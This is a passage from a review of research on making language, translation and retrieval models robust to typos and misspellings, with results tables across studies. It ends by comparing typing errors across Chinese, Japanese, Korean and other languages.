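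The edits also work better together. Their separate gains add up to 8.46 points, while the mixture gained 10.85. Substitution did slight harm alone, but the mixture lost 3.11 points without it. The amount of noise may explain part of this, because the full mixture changed four times as many words as any single edit did.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion help so much because both change the distances between letters, which forces the character filters to tolerate letters that are out of place. Another possibility is that random deletions often reproduce human errors exactly. A program can delete one letter from "whale" in only five ways, so it will soon produce any omission a person might make. It can replace one letter in 125 ways, so a given human error will rarely come up. But "whale" also has 156 possible insertions, and insertion still came second, so exact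 matches can't be the whole explanation. Which explanation is right matters for other languages, because tolerance for misplaced letters should carry over to a new language much better than familiarity with particular misspellings.

The studies differed in other ways too. Karpukhin and colleagues combined their character filters with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, while Belinkov and Bisk used an older recurrent network. Karpukhin and colleagues also put typos in at most 40% of words and drew new ones every epoch, whereas Belinkov and Bisk scrambled or mistyped nearly every word and reused a single noisy copy of the training data. The ablation tested the choice of edits but not these differences, so some of the improvement may be due to the lower typo rate, the fresh typos or the transformer.

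Random edits like these don't depend on an English error model, and the same method helped in all three languages, although all three use the Latin alphabet. Czech benefited least. This may be because the Czech errors came from people learning the language, who make many mistakes in word endings that random edits are unlikely to imitate. The Czech model also had only about half as much training data, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

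### Why it didn't help with Reddit posts

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their method on MTNT, a collection of professionally translated Reddit posts whose errors all occurred naturally. Typo training changed the score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French, which amounts to no effect. The researchers call this finding preliminary because they tried few variations.

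Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in one part of the collection are misspelt. With that few errors in the TED talks, a small gain would be expected, and it was about a point at best.

These posts are hard to translate mostly because of features other than typos, and training on misspelt words doesn't prepare a model for them. French users shorten "catholique" to "catho", for instance, a normal abbreviation that drops half the word. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, labelled the unusual features in 400 French sentences that two translation models had handled either very well or very badly, and found that names and erratic capital letters caused the most trouble. A character-based model turned the game "flappy bird"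 into "flappe bird", yet copied the name correctly when the writer had capitalised it. The same model also had trouble with hashtags, producing 8 hash signs on a test set whose reference translations contained 345.

Artificial noise can help with social media text if it imitates more than typos. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) describes training a translation system on noise designed to resemble such text. According to Sperduti and Moreo, the program that generated the noise inserted emoticons and extra common words as well as adding and deleting characters. Training on this noise recovered part of the quality that the system had lost on naturally noisy text. Peters and Martins contrast this result with Belinkov and Bisk's and call it an open question whether synthetic noise helps with natural errors. The two results conflict less than they seem to,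 because the studies used different artificial noise and tested different kinds of natural text.

### Later tests on real errors

Search engines provide a more direct test, because people mistype their queries. In dense retrieval, a model turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, trained such models on English queries with random character edits and tested them on artificial typos and on 60 real misspelt queries, each with a corrected version.

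A BERT model trained on clean queries scored 0.276 on the queries with real misspellings and 0.682 on the corrected versions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Adding typos to the training queries raised the score on misspelt queries to 0.398, and the researchers' own method raised it to 0.432. Their method trains the model to rank passages for a misspelt query as it would for the correctly spelt one, and also to match each passage to the right query. The table shows the share of the drop in score that was recovered for BERT and for CharacterBERT, a variant that builds its word vectors from letters.

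| Model and training | Artificial typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, typos added | 45% | 30% |
| BERT, Tasawong and colleagues' method | 62% | 38% |
| CharacterBERT, typos added | 60% | 39% |
| CharacterBERT, Tasawong and colleagues' method | 79% | 70% |

Training on artificial typos therefore helped with real ones in every case, but by less than tests on artificial typos suggested. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because 60 queries is a small sample and the two test sets used different ranking measures. Raising the number of misspelt versions of each query from 1 to 40 increased BERT's score on artificial typos only slightly, from 0.251 to 0.260, and lengthened training from 18 hours to 31.

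Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, saw an even wider difference between artificial and natural noise. LASER is a model that maps sentences with the same meaning to nearby vectors. They trained a second model, RoLASER, to give a noisy English sentence the vector that LASER gives the clean one. The training noise was all artificial and included keyboard typos, common misspellings, slang, abbreviations and missing spaces.

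The test was to match each noisy sentence with its clean version among all the clean sentences. On artificial noise, the error rate fell from 13.17% to 1.22%, a factor of almost 11. On real posts, the researchers report improvements by a factor of 2 for tweets and 1.7 for Reddit. The tweet figure means very little, because LASER made only two mistakes on 1,967 sentences (0.10%) and RoLASER made one. The Reddit result is more solid, with mistakes falling from 78 to 45 out of 1,922.

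The gains on artificial and natural noise are not directly comparable, because the artificial test added deliberately misleading candidates. RoLASER started from RoBERTa, a stronger pre-trained model, so some of its advantage over LASER may come from RoBERTa rather than from training on noise. Because the training noise included slang and abbreviations, the Reddit result doesn't isolate the effect of the typos.

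### Evidence from larger models, and from 2025 and 2026

Peters and Martins tested whether translation systems that cope well with artificial typos also cope well with real posts. They compared four systems without training any of them on typos. For artificial noise, they swapped two letters in a growing share of words and estimated how far quality would fall if every word had a swap. For natural noise, they used manually corrected tweets and measured how much worse the systems translated the originals than the corrected versions. In the English tweets, 6.9% of words were non-standard. The table shows the results for English into German, where a smaller loss is better.

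| System | Estimated loss, every word swapped | Loss on uncorrected tweets |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 73.61 | 6.54 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 22.45 | 2.73 |
| Tower (based on Llama 2) | 19.42 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.89 | 1.15 |

The ranking is the same on both tests, so artificial typos are a reasonable guide to which system will handle real posts best. They predict the size of its advantage poorly, since OPUS lost 19 times as many points as GPT-3.5 on swapped letters but less than 6 times as many on tweets. The comparison also can't show that typo training would produce the same benefit, because the systems differ in size, training data and much else.

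Research from 2025 and 2026 has added more evidence about artificial typos than about whether training on them helps with real ones. Tao and colleagues report that training on noise improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% and preserved performance on clean text, but all four kinds of noise they tested (random characters, keyboard typos, scanning errors and missing words) were synthetic. Sperduti and Moreo note that researchers have proposed few new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on them are expensive.

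There is now less reason to worry that training on typos damages performance on clean text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2, fine-tuned on three tasks with typos in about a tenth of the words in the affected texts. For English-to-French translation, Llama 2 scored 51.95 BLEU after clean fine-tuning and between 51.72 and 53.11 after fine-tuning with typos, depending on how much of the data had them. Most of the other scores also changed by less than two points. The study measured performance only on clean text, so it doesn't show whether the training helped the models handle typos.

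Tests of current models still rely heavily on synthetic errors. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses MulTypo, a generator that replaces letters according to the keyboard layout, and notes that the resulting text isn't meant to represent natural writing. Larger collections of real errors now exist. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) gathered more than 40,000 typos in several languages from Wikipedia's edit history and used them to compare existing multilingual models. The same collection could test whether a model trained on artificial typos does any better.

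## How much has typo training improved pre-trained models for English?

In 2021, Sengupta and colleagues trained BERT on artificial misspellings and tested it on English requests to an assistant, with misspellings that people had made. BERT is long out of date, but the study is still useful because it compares two points at which to add the errors, seven kinds of noise, and several ways of combining them.

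### Misspelt requests to an assistant

The noisy test sets were 893 ATIS questions about air travel and 700 SNIPS voice commands, with human misspellings in 15% of their words. The generator of Hasan and colleagues added errors to the training data, with a 20% chance of an error in each word, or about two errors per ATIS request. The table gives the F1 scores for slot labelling.

| Where the training errors were | ATIS clean | ATIS misspelt | SNIPS clean | SNIPS misspelt |
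|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.6 | 86.5 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| Pre-training text (5% of words) | 95.6 | 86.8 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| Task data (20% of words) | 95.5 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| Both | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 |

Task-time augmentation recovered 89% of the score lost to misspellings on ATIS and 80% on SNIPS, and changed scores on clean requests by only 0.1 points. Misspellings had hardly affected intent accuracy, so augmentation raised it only slightly on misspelt requests, from 97.3 to 97.8 on ATIS and from 98.7 to 98.8 on SNIPS.

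These shares are much higher than the 21 to 50% that Karpukhin and colleagues found for translation. One likely reason is that the requests have a small vocabulary. Outside the slots, ATIS contains only 430 different words and SNIPS 842, so the generator can produce many misspellings of each one. Sengupta and colleagues measured this kind of overlap only for abbreviations. Their artificial training data contained 74% of the human abbreviations in the SNIPS test and 40% of those in the ATIS test.

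The benefit to an ordinary user is smaller than the table suggests, because few people misspell 15% of their words. If the loss grows in proportion to the number of errors, a user who misspells 2% of words would gain about one point of slot F1 on ATIS and half a point on SNIPS. The reported gains may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried error rates from 10% to 30% and, according to their appendix, chose the best one using what appear to be the test sets.

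### Why errors in the pre-training text did so little

Adding errors to the pre-training text regained only 3% of the loss on ATIS and 14% on SNIPS. Combining this with task-time augmentation was no better than task-time augmentation alone, so the researchers dropped pre-training augmentation from the rest of the study.

The comparison leaves open whether pre-training augmentation can work. The pre-training text had a quarter of the error rate of the fine-tuning text, and 9,500 steps is a short addition to BERT's original training. The model then learned its task from clean requests, so nothing in that stage reinforced what it had learned about typos. A fair test would use the same error rate in pre-training and fine-tuning, and far more pre-training.

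Repeating task-time augmentation for every task is not much of a burden for a small model. Training BERT took about 13 minutes on ATIS and 23 on SNIPS, with or without misspellings. It could be more of a burden for a large model that has to perform many tasks.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

The seven kinds of noise, illustrated on "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", were:

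- Misspellings: "book a flite".
- Abbreviations: "San Jose 2 NYC".
- Capitals: the whole request in capital letters.
- Punctuation: a full stop after "NYC".
- Synonyms: "reserve a flight".
- Paraphrases: "can you book me a flight".
- Morphological variants, which change the form of a word: "start booking a flight".

Programs generated all the noise in the training data. For the test data, trained annotators wrote the noisy requests for five of the seven kinds of noise, and the researchers produced the other two automatically by capitalising requests and inserting human misspellings. They trained a separate model on each kind and tested it on all of them, averaging three runs. Training on one kind often helped with another, which they called "cross-noise robustness transfer".

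The table shows slot F1 for the three kinds of noise that most change how BERT's tokenizer splits words. The last two rows are explained below. The SNIPS score for misspelling training is 94.9 here and 95.3 in the earlier comparison.

| Training | ATIS misspelt | ATIS abbreviated | ATIS capitals | SNIPS misspelt | SNIPS abbreviated | SNIPS capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 86.5 | 78.0 | 22.7 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 5.0 |
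| Misspellings | 94.6 | 87.8 | 50.1 | 94.9 | 91.3 | 5.1 |
| Abbreviations | 90.0 | 90.8 | 36.2 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 3.0 |
| Capitals | 88.4 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Words split at random | 92.7 | 83.6 | 38.5 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 3.0 |
| Mixture of all kinds | 95.0 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 90.4 |

On ATIS, training on misspellings raised the score for abbreviations by 9.8 points, about three-quarters of the gain from training on abbreviations themselves. The researchers suggest that both kinds of noise make the model more familiar with word fragments. The abbreviation tests have only about 100 requests each, so small differences in score mean little.

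Capitals fit this explanation on ATIS but not on SNIPS. The version of BERT in the study distinguishes capital from small letters and has few fully capitalised words in its vocabulary, so its tokenizer splits "WOULD", for example, into "W", "O", "U" and "LD". On ATIS, misspelling training raised slot F1 on capitals from 22.7 to 50.1, more than a third of the way back to the clean score, and abbreviation training raised it to 36.2. Neither helped on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues write that training on other kinds of noise does not help with capitals, but their ATIS results contradict this.

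The contrast may arise because the two datasets use capitals differently. ATIS requests are mostly lowercase, so capitals give the model no information. SNIPS uses normal capitalisation, so a model can learn that a capital letter often begins a name. Every word in an all-capitals request then looks like part of a name, even to a model familiar with the fragments. The researchers' practical advice still holds for both datasets, since only training on capitals brought the scores close to normal.

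Typo training also helped with noise that contains no unusual fragments. On ATIS, it raised intent accuracy from 77.8 to 84.1 on paraphrases and from 76.8 to 81.7 on synonyms. The model trained on clean text relied on single words. When "plane" replaced "flight", for instance, it classified the query as a question about a type of aircraft. A typo in a key word during training presumably forces the model to use the rest of the sentence, so typo training may teach some reliance on context as well as familiarity with fragments.

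### Splitting words without misspelling them

Subword regularisation exposes a model to fragments without any typos. During training, a program sometimes divides a correctly spelt word in an unusual place. Taku Kudo proposed the method for translation in 2018, and Sengupta and colleagues adapted it to BERT. Each possible cut has a quarter of the weight of the whole word, so the model receives "fly" in one of three forms:

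- "fly" with a probability of two-thirds
- "f" and "ly" with a probability of one-sixth
- "f", "l" and "y" with a probability of one-sixth, because BERT's tokenizer divides "fl" again

On ATIS, this raised slot F1 on misspelt requests from 86.5 to 92.7, recovering about two-thirds of the loss, although the model had seen no misspellings in training. Much of the benefit of typo training on this dataset therefore doesn't depend on realistic typos or an English error model.

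The method helped less on SNIPS, where it regained only one point. It also lowered slot F1 on clean requests, from 94.5 to 92.8 on ATIS and from 97.0 to 93.9 on SNIPS. The splitting may have been too frequent. A longer word has more places to cut, so under the same rule "flight" stays whole only 44% of the time. The researchers did not report trying a lower rate.

### A recipe for every kind of noise

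To make one model that could handle every kind of noise, the researchers tried two mixtures. One used each kind at a rate of 10%, and the other used the rate that had worked best for each kind, such as 50% for capitals, 20% for misspellings and 10% for synonyms. The second mixture worked better, and the model trained on it handled misspelt requests about as well as one trained on misspellings alone.

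The study's main claim is that this recipe raised slot F1 on noisy requests by an average of 15 points. Capitalization accounted for about 70% of the total gain on ATIS and 90% on SNIPS. The recipe also reduced slot F1 on clean SNIPS requests from 97.0 to 95.8, and training took more than four times as long.

Neither subword regularisation nor adversarial logit pairing improved results overall when added to the recipe. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the model when its outputs for the clean and noisy copies of a request differ. Despite its name, it doesn't search for harmful typos. Adding it reduced the average gain in slot F1 on ATIS from 14.4 to 11.9 points and doubled the training time.

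### Search queries with typos

Search is a harder test because a query has only a few words, and a typo can obscure the most important one. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, trained two BERT models on English queries. The first, a retriever, searched 8.8 million passages for likely answers. The second, a re-ranker, processed the query together with each candidate passage to improve the order of the results.

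Their method gives each training query a 50% chance of getting a typo. The typo goes in one word of at least four letters and is chosen at random from five kinds: an extra letter, a missing letter, a random wrong letter, a letter from a neighbouring key, or two swapped letters. The relevant passage stays the same, so the model learns to find it with or without the typo.

The researchers tested the models on 6,980 queries, each with one artificial typo from the same five kinds. A query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appears in the top ten, and a model's score is the average over all queries.

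| Model | Training | Clean queries | Queries with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Clean | 0.296 | 0.141 |
| Retriever | With typos | 0.300 | 0.219 |
| Re-ranker | Clean | 0.379 | 0.250 |
| Re-ranker | With typos | 0.374 | 0.289 |

Typo training recovered half of the score the retriever lost to typos and 30% of what the re-ranker lost, and the small changes on clean queries were not statistically significant. After training, one typo still lowered the retriever's score by 27%. The remaining loss was much larger than in slot labelling, probably because the queries are short and cover every subject, so the misspelled word is often one the model rarely saw in training.

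Zhuang and Zuccon also give one example of a real typo, the query "sydeny climate". Without typo training, the retriever did not rank the relevant passage among its first 1,000 results. Typo training moved it up to 127th, which is still too low to help someone who reads only the first page of results.

Later researchers kept the typos but changed what the model learns from them. Self-Teaching and the method of Tasawong and colleagues also train the model to rank passages similarly for a query with and without typos. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) still uses the same five kinds of typo to train BERT retrievers.

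### Training on adversarial typos

Someone who wants to fool a model can choose typos that it handles badly. Spammers, for example, misspell words so that filters miss them while readers still understand them. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for this by searching for typos that make it fail and adding them to its training data.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared it with random typos on a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For the random version, they added one altered copy of every training example, with a single random edit. The adversarial version worked in a loop:

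1. Search for single-letter edits that make the current model misclassify a review.
2. Add a random selection of the successful ones to the training data, with the correct label.
3. Fine-tune the model on the enlarged data.
4. Search again, because the updated model has different weaknesses.
5. Stop when accuracy under attack no longer improves on separate development data.

In the test, the attack could swap, delete, insert or mistype letters inside a word, but not change its first or last letter. It skipped short and very common words. When allowed one edit, it tried every possible edit until the classification changed, so the model got credit for a text only if no edit changed its classification. A faster search such as HotFlip could not have found a more harmful single edit of the same kinds. When allowed two edits, the attack kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second.

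The table gives accuracy in per cent. The single-edit columns show what happened when the attack could use only one kind of edit.

| Training | Clean | Swap | Deletion | Wrong key | Insertion | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| With random typos | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| With adversarial typos | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 20.2 |

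Adversarial training beat training on random typos in every column except clean text, but neither protected the model much. When the attack could use any kind of edit, adversarial training raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, and training on random typos lowered it by 4.8. Against two edits, both did worse than no typo training. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the models fitted their training examples well but failed when the attack altered words that had not been altered in training. A separate program that restored the words before passing them to BERT did far better, with 75.0% accuracy under the one-edit attack.

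This failure doesn't contradict the gains on ordinary typos, because an attacker needs only one typo that works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 different typos are possible in a review, and that training reduces the number that fool the model from ten to five. A person who makes one of the 500 at random is now half as likely to fool the model, but an attacker who can try them all will still find one that does.

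Most of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into searching for typos that fool the model. A six-letter word has five places inside it for an extra letter, which allows 130 insertions, and the search may have to run the model on each one. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the search has to be repeated for each model. Typos they chose to fool BERT cut its accuracy by about 23 points, but the same typos lowered the accuracy of a classifier with a different design by only about 6. Damage on clean text was a smaller concern, since clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment.

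Sperduti and Moreo describe another form of adversarial training, used in RoSeq, a system for finding names in text. RoSeq calculates a change to the input that would increase the model's loss and includes the effect of that change in the training objective. It does this without producing misspelt text, so it needs no keyboard map or list of misspellings and could in principle suit any language.

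An ordinary writer could well overlook a harmful typo. Sun and colleagues showed sentences to ten people for three seconds each. The participants noticed a typo in 16 of 100 sentences when it was in the word most important to BERT, and in 20 of 100 when it was in a random word. Typos in very common words such as "it" were easier to see.

These results do little to justify the extra work of adversarial training for ordinary users. Pruthi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training only on typos chosen to fool the model, so their experiment doesn't show which works better on typos that people make by accident.

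### Large language models trained on noisy instructions

Recent studies have moved to models with billions of parameters that follow written instructions. Models usually learn to do this through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks, each written as an instruction with a suitable response. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested whether adding noise to the instructions during this tuning makes models more robust.

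They used about 123,000 English examples and altered the instructions in none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them. They divided the altered instructions equally among six kinds of noise. One was misspelling, and the other five deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. Misspelt instructions had typos, such as "givdn" for "given", in a quarter of their words. The rest of the input, such as a paragraph to summarise, was left unchanged.

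The next table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The noisy test altered all the instructions with the same six kinds of noise. "Noisy tuning" means all the training instructions contained noise.

| Model | Clean tuning, clean test | Clean tuning, noisy test | Noisy tuning, noisy test | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 6% |
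| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 78.1 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 85.8 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 2% |

The gains are small. Scores on the noisy test varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs, so only the larger Llama model shows a clear improvement. Noisy tuning did not lower scores on clean MMLU questions, and it raised the larger Llama model's score from 78.1 to 78.6.

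The results provide little evidence about typos in particular, because the researchers did not test misspellings separately, and deleting or replacing a word can remove information that no model could recover. The noisy mathematics scores are also hard to interpret. The smaller Qwen model scored about 13 when a quarter of the instructions contained noise and about 45 when all of them did, so something besides the noise must have affected the scores.

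On one test, noisy tuning only preserved the robustness a model already had. Before instruction tuning, the smaller Qwen model scored 54.9 with noise in every instruction on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Tuning on clean instructions reduced this to 50.6, although the model's score on clean instructions hardly changed. When half the tuning instructions contained noise, the model scored 54.8. The other three models didn't show this loss. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning improves performance on clean text but may make models more vulnerable to typos.

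Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on 25 English datasets with definite answers, adding noise to the prompts, and then tested the models on five classification tasks. One test used DeepWordBug, the attack closest to typos because it changes letters in important words. The table shows average accuracy on clean prompts and on prompts altered by DeepWordBug.

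| Model | No further training: clean / typos | Trained on noisy prompts: clean / typos | CoIPO: clean / typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 55.1 / 43.4 | 57.3 / 54.1 | 67.0 / 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75.3 / 72.1 | 77.9 / 78.0 | 83.9 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 80.0 / 74.6 | 80.2 / 79.6 | 85.0 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 84.2 / 71.9 | 84.2 / 84.2 | 85.4 / 84.5 |

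Plain training on noisy prompts removed nearly all the accuracy loss from typos in the three Qwen models and reduced it from 11.7 to 3.2 points in Llama. Before this training, the largest model lost the most accuracy to typos.

Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on the same data with clean prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the noise and how much from practice on similar tasks. Alajrami and colleagues made that comparison, which is probably one reason their gains look so much smaller. They also trained on general instructions and tested on different tasks, while Yang and colleagues trained and tested on similar ones.

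CoIPO is Yang and colleagues' own method. It compares the model's probabilities for the correct answer's tokens under three prompts: a noisy prompt, its clean version, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. The loss to be minimised is:

loss = difference between the noisy prompt and its clean version − difference between the noisy prompt and the unrelated prompt

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training therefore makes the probabilities for the two versions of a prompt more similar and those for unrelated prompts less similar.

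CoIPO had the highest accuracy on misspelt prompts at every size, but mainly because it was more accurate in general. Typos lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.0 points after CoIPO, compared with 3.2 after plain training, and the loss was not clearly smaller with CoIPO in any Qwen model. Plain training did, however, reduce Llama's accuracy on clean prompts from 62 to 41 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same, a drop that CoIPO avoided. CoIPO's effects outside the training tasks were mixed but mostly good. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 75.7 to 84.8 on school mathematics, while the 7-billion model fell from 35.6 to 32.8 on programming.

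Both studies used open models from 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these results don't show how much typo training would improve the best models of 2026.

### Noisy requests for computer code

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on programming task descriptions with typos, swapped letters, changed capitals, synonyms and rephrased sentences. They left the code unaltered. They measured relative degradation, which is the drop in score on noisy descriptions divided by the score on clean ones. If a model solves 40% of clean problems and 36% of noisy ones, its relative degradation is 10%.

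Training on noisy descriptions usually reduced relative degradation by around 4 to 6% and helped the least robust models most. It also usually lowered the share of clean problems solved by around 1 to 3%, compared with fine-tuning on clean data. This is a less favourable trade-off than in most of the other studies and may not be worthwhile for users who make few errors. These figures combine all kinds of noise, so the effect of typos alone could be better or worse.

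Developers can also continue training after a model is in use. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this without supplying correct answers. The model first cleans up a noisy request and writes several solutions to the cleaned version. A program uses the structure of the code to combine these solutions into a target, and the model is rewarded for reaching that target from the original noisy request. The paper reports consistent robustness gains on three benchmarks. A copy of the model could learn from users' requests in the background while the active version answers them. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it depends on the target being right. If the model misreads a typo during cleanup, it may learn to repeat the mistake.

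### How many errors to add

The English studies used very different error rates, partly because some applied the rate to words and others to whole queries or instructions. The table converts each rate to an approximate share of misspelt words.

| Study and training stage | What the program did | Misspelt words |
|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues, task data | Gave each word a 20% chance of an error | 20% |
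| Zhuang and Zuccon, task data | Put one typo in half the queries, which average six words | 8% |
| Sengupta and colleagues, pre-training text | Misspelt 5% of words | 5% |
| Alajrami and colleagues, instruction tuning | Misspelt a quarter of the words in one-sixth of the instructions | 4% |

Only the two highest typo rates brought clear gains, but the studies differ too much to show that the rate was the cause. Alajrami and colleagues saw little change when they varied the share of noisy instructions. After tuning with noise in 25, 50, 75 or 100% of instructions, the smaller Qwen model scored 69.1 or 69.2 on the noisiest version of MMLU. But even when every instruction was noisy, only about one instruction word in 24 contained a typo.

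For task data, a reasonable starting point is to add typos to 10 to 20% of words and keep the clean copies as well. This is well above most people's error rate because the purpose is to show the model many different errors. The labels must stay correct. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, reversing the labels of 40% of the training reviews cut the accuracy of a small Qwen2 model from 94.4% to 57.7%, whereas typos in the same share of reviews hardly changed it. A program that sometimes changes the right answer by turning a word into another real word could therefore do more harm than one that makes too many obvious typos.

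## How do typing and spelling errors differ between languages?

The studies in the previous section trained and tested their models in English, so their results are a good guide to another language only if its writers make similar errors. Everyone who types hits wrong keys, but languages differ in how often writers misspell words by ear, drop accents, choose the wrong ending, misplace spaces or pick the wrong word from a menu.

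### What language experts found

Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, inserted errors that people had corrected on Wikipedia into clean sentences and asked language experts to name the type of each error. The sentences were translated ATIS questions about air travel, except in Turkish. Typos and misspellings appeared in several languages. Homophone errors, which replace a word or character with one that sounds the same, appeared only in Chinese. Wrong conversions into kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, appeared only in Japanese, and plain Latin letters in place of native ones appeared only in Turkish.

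| Expert's label | Language | Correct | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Chinese | 列出 (*lièchū*, "list") | 例出 (*lìchū*) |
| Diacritic | Spanish | más ("more") | mas |
| Preposition | French | de Memphis à Seattle | à Memphis à Seattle |
| Homophone | Chinese | 洛杉矶 (*Luòshānjī*, "Los Angeles") | 洛杉机 (same sound) |
| Kanji conversion | Japanese | 以前 (*izen*, "before") | 依然 (*izen*, "still") |
| Native letter replaced | Turkish | için ("for") | icin |

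Several of these errors are small but remove information that a booking assistant needs. The French error hides which city the traveller is leaving from. The Japanese error is in the word "before", in a request for a flight before 2:30 in the afternoon.

The labels make the languages look more different than they are. Homophone errors are also common in the French Wikipedia edits that Belinkov and Bisk used, and English writers confuse "their" and "there". The Turkish error is much like the Spanish one, since both writers left a mark off a letter. Stickland and colleagues also selected errors for Chinese and Japanese by different rules, because changing one character in these languages often produces an unrelated word. They picked homophones and synonyms for Chinese and conversion errors for Japanese, which must partly explain why the experts found those types there.

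The samples were also small. The experts rated 45 sentences per language and then 60 more, with errors in at most a fifth of the words. An error type that no expert reported in a language may be rare there rather than absent.

### One slip, four results

Swapping two keystrokes is the same movement on any keyboard, but its effect on the text differs greatly between languages. The English and Korean rows below are illustrations, and the other two rows come from research on their languages.

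| Language | Intended keys | Keys pressed | Intended text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | f l i g h t | f l i h g t | flight | flihgt |
| Chinese | d i e r | d i r e | 第二 ("second") | 地热 ("geothermal heat") |
| Japanese | s a n k a | s a n a k | 参加 ("participation") | 三亜k (meaningless) |
| Korean | ㄱ ㅏ ㅁ | ㄱ ㅁ ㅏ | 감 (*gam*) | ㄱ마 |

A typing error in English leaves the rest of the word intact, so a reader can easily guess what was meant. Chinese and Japanese typists use an input method, software that turns keystrokes into characters of another script. The software also converts mistyped keystrokes, so one error can replace every character of a word.

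For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to retype Chinese questions from existing tests. In a question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church, one typist entered "re" for "er" in pinyin, which turned "second" into "geothermal heat". Because "geothermal heat" is an ordinary word, only the context reveals the mistake, as with the bad autocorrections that Shah and de Melo imitated in English.

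The Japanese example comes from Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*. The software converted "sana" into two characters and left the "k" unconverted, because a Japanese syllable can't end in k. In another example from the paper, someone types "nosetu" instead of "noseru" (乗せる, "place on") and gets の節, which contains the word for "phrase".

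Korean needs no menu, but several letters, called jamo, make up each syllable block. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe two possible results of a slip. It can produce another valid syllable or leave loose letters that belong to no syllable. Suppose someone is typing 감기 ("a cold"):

- Pressing the key next to ㅏ gives 검기, in which the first block is still a valid syllable.
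- Missing the ㅁ gives 가기, which means "going".
- Typing a letter twice leaves a loose letter beside the block.
- Swapping the last two letters of the first block breaks it up.

Lee and Lee's program writes the swapped version as three separate letters, ㄱㅁㅏ. A standard Korean keyboard joins the last two into 마, as in the table above, so even a generator designed for Korean can produce text that people wouldn't type.

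Hindi letters also combine. The word स्कूल ("school") consists of five stored characters: s, a sign that joins it to the next consonant, k, a sign for the vowel, and l. Stickland and colleagues give the misspelling सकउल, which omits the joining sign, so s and k stand apart, and replaces the vowel sign with a separate vowel letter. A program that deletes characters at random could produce the first change but not the second.

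### How often hands slip in Korean and English

Although the results look very different, the slips may be fairly similar. Lee and Lee classified 729,755 real Korean input errors from a public collection that covers both typing and voice input. The table compares the typing errors with those in the English eBay queries of Hasan and colleagues.

| Error | Korean typing errors | English search queries |
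|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 39.5% | 43% |
| Missing letter | 19.6% (final consonants only) | 18% |
| Extra letter | 12.9% (repeated letters only) | 33% |
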